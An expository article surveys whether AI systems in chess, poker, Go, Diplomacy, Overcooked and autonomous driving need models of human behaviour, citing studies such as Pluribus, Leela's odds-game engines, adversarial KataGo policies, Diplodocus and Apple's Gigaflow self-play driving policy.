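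The search shows what kind of opponent AlphaZero prepared for. At each position $s$ that it considers, it explores the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average estimated result after that move, $P$ is the network's first guess at how promising it is, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term sends the search towards promising moves that it has tried less often. The program uses the same rule for both sides, each time from the point of view of the player to move. The opponent in its search is therefore a copy of AlphaZero that looks for the best reply.

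*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that the larger version of AlphaGo Zero learned from up to 29 million games, and that AlphaZero needed 44 million to overtake Stockfish 8, the reigning computer chess champion. The AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Most of AlphaZero's strength must therefore have come from what its network had learned, and none of that came from records of human play.

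On the loosest definition, AlphaZero still has a model of humans. Strong human players look for good moves, so a network that recognises good moves will predict theirs better than chance. But it would predict any strong player's moves in the same way, and it has no information about the mistakes that people in particular tend to make, because self-play contains no examples of them.

### Pluribus and six-player poker

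Poker is a harder test because players hide their cards and bluff, and human professionals pay close attention to one another's habits. Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and they trained it without records of games played by humans or earlier programs.

Pluribus learned poker by playing against copies of itself. After each hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and worked out how much better or worse every other available action would have done. It could calculate this because the other players all used its own strategy. It added the differences to running totals, called counterfactual regret, and then chose actions with higher totals more often. Computing the basic strategy took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 in rented computing time.

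During play it searched for improvements to this strategy. The search allowed for opponents who might continue with the basic strategy or with versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. It also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would not give away the hand it actually held. This takes account of what any observant opponent could infer. It illustrates Arbital's distinction between modelling other agents in general and modelling human beings realistically.

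Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. Five at a time played against one copy of the program, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the humans could track the tendencies of Pluribus and of each other. Pluribus used a fixed strategy and did not adapt to its opponents.

Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about five big blinds every hundred hands, which is a very high rate among professionals. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before the cards are dealt. Luck makes the win rate uncertain, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. The program's results held fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals had not found a weakness to exploit. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000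 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

The minimax guarantee does not explain this success, because it covers only two players. With three or more, each player can follow an equilibrium strategy without the combination being an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which lemonade sellers choose places around a ring, each wanting to be as far as possible from the others. If the ring is a clock face and there are three sellers, standing at 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so is 1, 5 and 9. But if one seller takes 12 from the first arrangement and another takes 1 from the second, they end up side by side.

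The learning method used by the poker program Pluribus is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when there are more than two players. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that beat professionals in practice, and they succeeded. It probably helped that poker players mostly act for themselves. The result is evidence that a program can sometimes succeed without a model of humans even when no theorem guarantees it, but it is weak evidence about games that depend on partners or shifting alliances.

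### Chess with a piece missing

The guarantee does not help a player whose position is already lost. When a chess player gives odds, they start the game without a queen, rook or knight, and the other side should win with correct play. The value $v$ is then a loss for the player giving odds, who can avoid losing only if the opponent makes a mistake.

Suppose the losing side can choose between two moves. The first loses slowly, and human opponents fail to win only 5% of the time. The second loses at once to a single good reply, but people miss that reply 40% of the time. A search that assumes best play by both sides scores both moves as losses, so it has no basis for choosing between them. A program with information about human error will choose the second because opponents are more likely to go wrong.

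Since 2023 the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's methods, have added such information in stages. The first addition, a setting called contempt, was hardly a model. It gave the engine the gap between the two players' ratings on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. For games in which one side starts without a knight, Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) suggested a gap of 250 points. The setting changed the engine's estimates of its chances of winning, drawing or losing, but not the moves its network suggested.

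The next stage put human play into the training data. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes retraining the network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human players. The retrained version then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws. In a December 2025 discussion, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the public versions of the program, and other developers said they had used between 100,000 and 500,000 games for each network. Leela played these games a piece down against networks trained on human games, including some from the Maia project. The two sides never swapped colours, so the new network could learn to give odds with one colour and to predict human play with the other.

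Two matches at knight odds suggest how much this helped. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that David Navara beat the version with only the contempt setting in March 2024, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December, Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, played the retrained version and had one win, six losses and seven draws. The change is large, but two short matches with different players are not a controlled experiment.

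Joshi made a stricter comparison by changing only the search. His method, search-contempt, selects Leela's own moves as AlphaZero does. For the opponent's moves, it follows the same rule until it has visited a position a set number of times. It then freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply and samples from them. If the simulated opponent overlooks something after a brief look, it will therefore keep overlooking it, however long Leela searches.

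Joshi tested both methods without Leela's queen against the same fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The middle column shows that, past a certain point, more search made Leela worse at giving odds, because it started to play like an ordinary strong engine. Given enough time, ordinary search finds the refutation of each trap and stops setting traps. With the opponent's weakness held fixed, extra search only helped. When the developers added the method to the public programs, the programs' rating against people online rose by about 150 points, enough for Leela to take about 70% of the points in a match that would otherwise be even.

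In January 2025, before search-contempt, Leela beat Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, by 8.5 to 0.5 at knight odds in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura in two blitz matches later that year, by 14 to 2 at knight odds and then by 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records a March 2026 challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

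People do better against Leela when they have time to think. In the same week as Caruana's defeat, Joel Benjamin won a slow match at knight odds with two wins, one loss and five draws, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), a discussion among chess programmers. At a slow tournament in November 2025, Leela won 18 of 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5 against a field with an average rating of 2166. From these games and earlier blitz against top grandmasters, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that the rook-odds version performs at a rating of 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games. That difference is nearly 600 points, while people usually play about 500 points better at slow chess than at blitz. The larger gap is consistent with Leela depending on human error somewhat more than ordinary engines do.

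It is less clear how much of this improvement is specific to human opponents. An undated post on the chess site Lichess, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, attributes the style to exploiting humans. Its examples include a knight retreat that worsens Leela's position but avoids an exchange, and odd pawn formations that few players have practised against. Kaufman disagreed with a similar explanation for avoiding exchanges. He argued that being behind by 8 pieces to 9 is better than being behind by 4 to 5, so the weaker side should keep pieces on the board against machines too. He reported that the specialised versions are far better than normal engines at giving odds to programs that imitate humans, and probably better by a smaller but still clear margin against traditional engines.

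So part of what Leela learned is how to play with fewer pieces. Joshi's search also requires only an opponent that makes mistakes, which could be a weak machine. The human-like training partners are the strongest evidence that information about people in particular is useful, but they provide only a model of behaviour, which the developers had to add. Self-play between two copies of Leela, one of them missing a queen, would include no human errors to learn from.

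The model is also crude about individual opponents. Leela's settings assume each opponent is strong enough to score half the points at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition. In the November tournament, weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on and often lost. As a result, Leela's performance rating was higher against players with master titles than against the field as a whole.

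People can in turn exploit a program tuned to exploit them, as in rock-paper-scissors. Xiong said that many earlier games against Leela's queen-odds version had helped him. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur, posted three draws against the rook-odds version. He locked the pawns together and moved a knight or his king back and forth between two squares, in one game until move 125. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a player credited a win to an opening line about 250 years old.

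### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Programs that don't model their opponents can have exploitable weaknesses too. Self-play only approximates an equilibrium, and the minimax guarantee holds only for an exact one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

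Adversarial programs trained against KataGo beat it by leading it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help.

Self-play teaches a program about the positions its own games reach. If neither copy ever tries a line of play, neither learns how to answer it, so a program that is far stronger than any human in familiar positions can be helpless in others. This problem appeared in video games before Go. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that the programs that beat top players at *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II* started losing to humans who had gained experience against them. They suggested that this may have happened because the training methods were not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

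The obvious defence is to train the program against the attack. Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness survived in versions of KataGo trained this way. Joshi has proposed using search-contempt in ordinary self-play, so that a program looks for positions that it misjudges. In one of his chess examples, Leela's network rated a position as level, at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, when its true value was about −0.82. Ordinary search avoided that position, so training would never have corrected the error, but search-contempt steered play towards it. In a match of 100 games between the two methods, each at settings suited to producing training games, search-contempt won 37 and lost 17. Joshi suggests that training on games played with search-contempt could make programs harder to attack, but he has not tested this against an adversarial policy.

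A model of human players would probably not have protected KataGo. The program's errors were about the board, and records of earlier human games would have helped little against an attack that people learned from a machine. KataGo lacked experience with opponents unlike itself, and those opponents did not have to be human.

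## Diplomacy and Overcooked: playing with people as partners

A chess program does better than planned when its human opponent blunders, but when a program and a person share a goal, the person's blunder hurts them both. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two tiny games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, a program that assumes perfect play chooses a branch worth 3 points and gets 7 if the human slips. In the cooperative game, it chooses a branch worth 8 and gets 1, the worst possible result, if the human slips.

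A program can also do badly with a partner who makes no mistakes, because there is often more than one good way to share the work.

### Two cooks and a counter

Suppose a program and a person carry ingredients around a counter in the middle of a kitchen. They serve 10 soups in a shift if they walk in the same direction, but none if they walk in opposite directions, because they block each other.

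| Soups served | Person goes clockwise | Person goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Program goes clockwise | 10 | 0 |
| Program goes anticlockwise | 0 | 10 |

Both cooks going clockwise is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going anticlockwise. Self-play will settle on one of these, but nothing in the rules favors the one that people use. In a competitive game, each copy earns rewards by exploiting the other's weaknesses, so training keeps producing new experience. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) points out that cooperative partners, by contrast, have nothing to gain by leaving an equilibrium once they have found it.

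Suppose that 80% of people walk clockwise. A program that learned to walk clockwise will average 8 soups with them, and one that learned to walk anticlockwise will average 2, although each serves 10 when paired with a copy of itself. The minimax guarantee that protects chess programs is of little use here, because the most a program can guarantee is an average of 5 soups, by picking its direction at random, while two cooks who agree can serve 10.

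Knowing which way most people walk raises the average from 5 to 8, and knowing which way this particular person will walk raises it to 10. Either fact would give the program a very simple human model. But a program that can see the person's first step could follow them and serve nearly 10 without knowing anything about people beforehand.

Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with a new partner without further training or an agreed plan. More computing power does not produce it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a program trained entirely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English in a game with free conversation. Carroll and colleagues give an example from the cooperative card game Hanabi. Programs that trained together came to use the hint "red"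 or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would understand straight away.

### Diplomacy from scratch

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. Only one player can win outright, but doing so is almost impossible without help from the others. Everyone writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it exactly matches that player's order. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

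Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, built an agent called DORA that learned this version without any human games. One neural network proposed plausible orders for every player, and another estimated how good the resulting positions were. On each turn of its practice games, DORA searched for an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, and training then moved both networks towards the results. A turn can have more than $10^{20}$ sets of orders, so DORA also looked for better ones by making small changes to those it already favoured.

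DORA first played a popular zero-sum variant for two players, France against Austria. Top players of the variant could practise against it before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria, and its score averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for chance.

With seven players, a program's score depended on which programs it played with. If a game ends in a draw, a player who holds $C_i$ centres scores $C_i^2/\sum_j C_j^2$, so seven equally good players average 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program that learned from human games, scored 11%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA was therefore strong, but mainly when playing with copies of itself. It scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a program trained on more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*), while SearchBot scored 49.4%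 against the same opponents.

DORA also did badly with unfamiliar AI players. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained it again from a different random start, each version did badly among six copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. A related agent did much better among SearchBots, at 36.3%, because it started from networks trained on human games and kept drawing its candidate orders from human play. Among six DORAs, it scored only 3.2%. Human data evidently helped by steering the agent towards conventions that SearchBot shared, and didn't give it a general ability to play well with unfamiliar partners.

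### Staying close to human play

These seven-player tests used programs in place of people. The 2022 paper tested DORA and its successors in games with real people. It also addressed problems with two obvious ways of using human data. Programs that only imitate people tend to play worse than the people they copy, and programs that start from imitation and continue by self-play drift away from human conventions.

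The remedy was to charge the agent for departing from predicted human play. In the agent's calculations, each player $i$ maximises

$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ gives the probabilities with which the player chooses each set of orders, $\pi_{-i}$ gives everyone else's, and $u_i$ is the expected payoff. The human model is $\tau_i$, a network's prediction of what a person would do in the same position. The distance between the two policies is

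$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

which is zero when they agree and grows as the player favours orders that people rarely give. The number $\lambda_i$ sets the price of that distance.

Suppose the network predicts that people will attack 90% of the time and retreat 10% of the time, but retreating would raise the player's expected score by 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best compromise is to retreat 12% of the time, barely more than people do. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it is to retreat 45% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.001$, the player almost always retreats.

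The agent, named Diplodocus, draws a separate $\lambda$ for each player from a range, so it prepares both for opponents who follow human habit closely and for opponents who mostly look for the best move. It then picks its own orders with a low $\lambda$, which lets it favor the best move over human habit while still expecting the other players to behave like people. It trained through self-play with the same penalty, so it also learned what positions are worth when strong, human-like players continue from them.

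Bakhtin and colleagues recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, for a tournament of 200 games. Each game had six people and one program, all anonymous. The people knew a program was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus took part, along with DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to score as high as possible against opponents who play exactly as the imitation network predicts. Each program played 50 games. The ranks below cover the 43 participants, both people and programs, who played at least five games.

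| Program | Use of human data | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for departing from human play | 27% | 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Same, with a lower penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to imitated humans | 23% | 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 3% | 32 |

The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The tournament results don't show whether Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. But in a larger set of games among programs, the Diplodocus versions scored 28% and 29%, and BRBot scored 18%. It probably helps if a model of humans allows for people playing better than the programs that imitate them.

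Three expert players also reviewed some of the games without knowing which program was which. All of them named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, though one called the other version very weak. Another wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what humans were likely to do. As Turkey, for instance, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, and it did not allow for vindictiveness. The imitation network behind Diplodocus learned only to predict orders, so if its predictions reflected grudges at all, that was because grudges help to predict what people do next.

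Meta's Cicero, which later played the version with negotiation, also used players' messages to predict their orders. A player's promise of support could therefore change Cicero's prediction of that player's orders.

### Overcooked: practising with an imitation of people

Diplodocus and DORA differ in more than their knowledge of people, and in Diplomacy even partners are rivals. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simpler test, based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which both players receive the same reward. The players are cooks who put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve it.

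The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, about 16 long games in each, and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained an agent to cook with this imitation as its partner. For comparison, they trained some agents only by self-play and others within a small population of artificial agents. Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent.

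The agent trained with imitated humans scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In one kitchen the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup from it while the human filled the bottom one. In another they kept going round in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with imitated humans used both pots and often adapted to its partner's route.

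A poor model of humans brought less benefit. Carroll and colleagues suspected that the advantage vanished in two kitchens because the model imitated people badly there. In simulation, a planning program that relied on a slightly wrong model of its partner got stuck in loops.

They also raised an objection to their own conclusion. The imitation is more erratic than a self-play partner, so practising with it exposes an agent to more situations. The agent may have benefited from this variety rather than from the imitation's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, but proposed a test in which a single agent would learn to cook in any kitchen. An agent trained by self-play might then have to learn the general conventions that humans use.

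### Good partners that never practised with people

Training an agent with varied partners turned out to help a lot. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they could settle on different habits. They saved a copy of each agent before training, another about halfway to its final score, and a third at the end, which gave 96 partners of very different skill. A final agent then learned to work with all of these partners, and had to adapt to them because they no longer changed. They called the method fictitious co-play.

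In the study, 114 people played 20 one-minute rounds of *Overcooked* with various agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, within a shared population, or with a model that imitated humans. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner.

The final agent needed practice with the clumsy partners. When it practised only with fully trained ones, its deliveries per round fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Adding more partners helped up to a point, as deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 self-play agents in training to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

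This is strong evidence that an agent can become a good partner without human data, but weaker evidence that human data adds nothing. Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five games between humans in each kitchen, and they used half of that data to build the simulated human for testing. The rival agent therefore practised with a rather crude imitation of a human. They suggested that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work even better.

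*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) produced variety in a different way, by training an agent on a set of deliberately different conventions. Across games with 25 people in one kitchen, the agent's average score was higher than the 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner.

Jha and colleagues then ran an experiment close to the one Carroll's team had proposed. Their agent practised only with copies of itself, but in many different kitchens, drawn from about $10^{17}$ possible layouts. The researchers kept the five standard kitchens out of its training and invited 80 people to play with it in the two hardest, 40 in each. The agent did significantly better than a fictitious co-play agent that had trained in those kitchens.

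This makes sense if arbitrary conventions stop working when the kitchen changes. Keeping out of the other cook's way is useful in any kitchen, unlike a habit such as walking to the third square from the left, which is useless once the onions have moved. The agent collided with people less than any of its rivals. Agents that had trained in a single kitchen scored nothing in 100 newly generated ones.

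One rival, E3T, still served more soups with people. It had the advantage of having trained in the test kitchens, but Jha's agent remained behind even after some extra practice there. E3T also has an extra network that predicts its partner's actions, which may explain part of the gap. Jha and colleagues noticed that their own agent gave way to people even when that meant serving fewer soups, which may explain some of it too. People rated Jha's agent as the more pleasant partner.

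### A model of people or a model of partners

An agent that has never played with a person can still have a model of people. A fictitious co-play agent trains with partners that dawdle, get stuck or suddenly switch pots, as people do. What it learns about partners in general will apply to people to some extent, as AlphaZero's knowledge of good moves applies in games against grandmasters.

It is harder to say how much, if at all, such an agent predicts what its partner will do. An agent can step aside whenever someone approaches without predicting where that person is going, and this works with almost any partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) argues that training one agent with a large pool of partners tends to produce this kind of compromise, which works reasonably well with every partner but isn't fully adapted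 to any of them.

Some evidence supports the other side. Jha and colleagues found that their method failed when the agent had no memory of earlier moves. In one of their simplest tests, two agents had to reach different squares on an open grid, and an agent without memory never scored above zero. Both agents could see the whole grid, so they did not need memory to know where things were. An agent most likely uses memory to track how its partner has behaved, although memory might also help it stick to its own plan.

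A game from Ni and colleagues shows how far this kind of tracking can replace prior knowledge. Alice has her own fixed code for turning numbers into letters, and Bob has never met her. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, or pass for no points. He then sees the number.

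Bob loses half a point a round on average if he guesses blindly, so if he cannot adapt, he should always pass. If he can remember earlier rounds, he can pass the first time each of three letters appears, work out the fourth by elimination, and guess correctly from then on, earning about 13 of the 16 points. Knowing Alice's code in advance would earn him only 3 more.

With a code of 1,000 words, Bob would have to pass 999 times before he knew them all, so a dictionary would be very useful. The same reasoning probably explains why varied artificial partners are enough in *Overcooked* but human data has mattered so much in Diplomacy. A small kitchen allows few conventions, and a cook's next few steps show which one they are using. Diplomacy allows far more, and a player who guesses wrong about an ally can lose the game before having time to learn. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues noted that methods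 without human data had not yet been shown to compete with people in large cooperative games.

Training with varied partners also may not prepare an agent for people who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. A fictitious co-play agent added onions to the pot anyway, producing worthless mixed soups. It had practised only with partners that had learned to maximise the same score, so it was not prepared for someone with another aim. Designers can add partners with unusual tastes to the pool, but they then have to decide which tastes people are likely to have.

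### Inferring what a partner intends

Ni and colleagues built an agent to infer its partner's intentions before choosing how to help. They grouped ten artificial partners by how well they cooperated with one another and trained a specialist agent for each group. Other networks learned to infer which of 44 things a partner was trying to do, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. With a new partner, the agent keeps checking which group's behaviour fits best and switches to that group's specialist.

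This agent matched or beat a single generalist in six of seven *Overcooked* kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the room. The paper's title mentions theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend, but the agent may not need to infer much about either. When Ni and colleagues replaced the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, average performance fell only slightly. Modelling the partners' behaviour alone would apparently have provided most of the benefit. All the partners were artificial, so the size of the benefit with people is unknown.

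An agent might also learn about other minds by studying its own. In *MetaMind* (2026), by Wang, Shelim and colleagues, each agent learns to infer the goal and beliefs behind its own past actions, then applies the same inference to others. In simulated battles, the agents' win rate was 54% higher than that of earlier systems that also worked without central coordination. This method would give an agent a psychological model without needing data about anybody else. It could fail with people, though, because they may not think like the agent. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents, which in effect expect their partner to resemble them, predicted human actions poorly.

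In all these systems, a designer decided to include the inference. Simulated evolution can show when it appears by itself, because strategies that earn more leave more copies in the next generation. Tom Lenaerts and three co-authors report that theory of mind and optimistic beliefs emerge together in a sequential dilemma with growing rewards, in a paper from the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

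A simple game of this type suggests why the conditions matter. Two players take turns to stop or continue. Whoever stops on turn $t$ gets $t+2$ points and the other gets $t$, so both gain if the game goes on, but each would rather be the one to end it. Players who reason backwards from the last turn, and expect each other to do the same, conclude that the first player should stop immediately, taking 3 points and leaving the other with 1. In a population where everyone does this, being able to predict a partner brings no extra points, so there is no reason for the ability to spread.

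Suppose that some players carry on for a while. Against a partner who would stop on turn 6, a player who foresees it can stop on turn 5 and collect 7 points, instead of 6 for waiting too long or 3 for stopping immediately. Prediction therefore helps when partners vary and waiting can earn more points. Two players who both overestimate how long the other will continue may also reach the later, higher-scoring turns together, and both earn more points than they would have with accurate beliefs. Selection for good results can then favour a model of other minds that is partly wrong.

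## Self-driving cars: sharing the road with people

Two drivers who meet at a junction may both want to go first, but neither wants a crash, so driving is partly competitive and partly cooperative. Most self-driving cars handle this with a model of human behavior that their designers deliberately built in. A 2025 study showed how well a simulated car can drive without any records of human driving.

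### How a car predicts other road users

A conventional system works in three stages. Software first turns the readings from cameras and other sensors into tracks, which record where each nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian has been and how fast it was moving. A prediction model then proposes several paths each one might take over the next few seconds and assigns each path a probability. Finally, a planner chooses a path for the car that should be safe and comfortable given those predictions.

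Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a research model of this kind from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It receives five seconds of history: the position, heading, speed and size of each road user, along with the state of the traffic lights and a map of the road. It then predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users together, and one of them can be the Waymo car itself. The model divides movement into small standard steps, much as a language model divides text into pieces, and predicts them in order:

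$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{m=1}^{8} p(a_t^m \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

Here $S$ is the scene, $a_t^m$ is the step road user $m$ takes at time $t$, and $A_{<t}$ is all the steps the eight road users took before then. Because each step depends on everyone's earlier steps, the other cars in a predicted future can respond if the Waymo car edges forward. Running the model many times produces many possible futures. Grouping similar futures leaves a few candidates, and the share of runs in each group can serve as that candidate's probability.

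Baniodeh and colleagues trained driving models on data from 447,000 hours on the road with human safety drivers at the wheel. Larger models trained on more data made better predictions and drove better in simulation. For a given amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suspect that driving models need relatively more data because unusual situations are rare.

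This is a behavioural model, trained only to predict movement. Its inputs do not include where a pedestrian is looking or whether a driver is waving someone through. It may still learn to represent something close to an intention, since a car that slows and drifts towards the kerb is probably about to turn.

### What the prediction is worth at a left turn

Suppose a self-driving car, in a country that drives on the right, has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. Waiting for that car to pass takes 6 seconds. Turning at once loses no time if the oncoming car turns off into a side street first, as 60% of cars do here. If it comes straight on, somebody has to make an emergency stop, which the designers count as a loss of 300 seconds. Turning at once is worthwhile only if the chance of the oncoming car coming straight on is below 6/300, or 2%. Based on the 60% average alone, that chance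 is 40%, so a self-driving car with no other information should always wait.

Suppose the car also has a forecast based on how the oncoming car is slowing and where it is in its lane. On half of approaches, the forecast gives a 99% chance that the oncoming car will turn off, and on the other half it gives 21%. In the first case, the self-driving car should turn at once, for an expected loss of $0.01 \times 300 = 3$ seconds instead of the 6 it would lose by waiting. In the second, it should still wait. The forecast saves an average of 1.5 seconds a turn, while a perfect one would save 3.6.

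This saving depends on the forecast being right about rare behaviour. If 3% of the drivers who seem sure to turn off actually go straight, turning at once loses the car 9 seconds on average, so it would do better to ignore the forecast and wait.

The planner also needs to account for how other drivers react to the car. Suppose that creeping forward adds 1 second, and that half of the drivers who would have come straight on respond by clearly slowing down to let the car turn. On the doubtful approaches, creeping then saves the 6-second wait about 40% of the time, for an average net saving of 1.4 seconds. A planner that treated the other driver's path as fixed would count the added second but not the saving.

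### Gigaflow: 1.6 billion kilometres without human data

A self-driving car may not have to learn from human driving, even though all these numbers depend on what drivers do. The strongest evidence for this is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), in which a team at Apple built a simulator called Gigaflow and trained a driving policy in it entirely by self-play.

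One small neural network controlled every moving road user, up to 150 of them in each of 38,400 simulated worlds. Each road user had its own destination and could see the positions and speeds of others nearby, but not where they were going. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving. It took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's rate of under $5 per million km, it cost less than $8,000.

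The researchers then tested the policy on three standard benchmarks without further training. The earlier systems in the table had the advantage of being built or trained for the benchmark they were tested on.

| Benchmark | What controls the other vehicles | Gigaflow's score out of 100 | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Hand-written rules | 94.7 | 88.3 |
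| nuPlan | A car-following formula, along lane centres | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | A car-following formula, along recorded human paths | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The nuPlan and Waymax scenes begin as real ones, with vehicles where people had driven them. A formula then sets the other vehicles' speeds, accelerating each towards a preferred speed and slowing it as the gap ahead shrinks. No person responds to what the Gigaflow car does, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues are generous in describing the policy as driving among recorded human drivers (see the second column). The scenes are also short, at 8 to 14 seconds.

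The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed them all and blamed more than half on the formula-driven cars, some of which swerved into the policy's car. They judged that the policy could have avoided only five.

In a separate test, every vehicle used the policy at cautious settings, and Gigaflow averaged 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. That comparison doesn't show that Gigaflow is safer than a person, because it shared the road with copies of itself rather than with people, as human drivers must.

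A fourth benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, comes closer to measuring how well a system models people. It scores how closely simulated road users reproduce the recorded movements of real ones. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.50 for a policy that never moves anyone, 0.66 for the best listed system trained on human driving, and 0.72 for the recordings themselves. Gigaflow had apparently learned much of what careful drivers have in common, since it did well on the parts of the score that concern avoiding collisions and staying on the road. But it had apparently not learned how fast people choose to drive. On matching human speeds it scored 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the best system trained on human driving and 0.56 for the recordings.

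### What the designers put in

The Gigaflow policy was trained without any recordings of people, but its designers built some of their knowledge of traffic into the simulator. They rewarded the policy for reaching destinations, keeping to the middle of a lane and facing the right way along it. They penalised collisions, leaving the road, harsh braking, reversing and running red lights.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that agents that practise only with each other have no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. The lane rewards supply that reason. The two cooks at the counter had the same problem, but picking the wrong direction on a road has much worse consequences.

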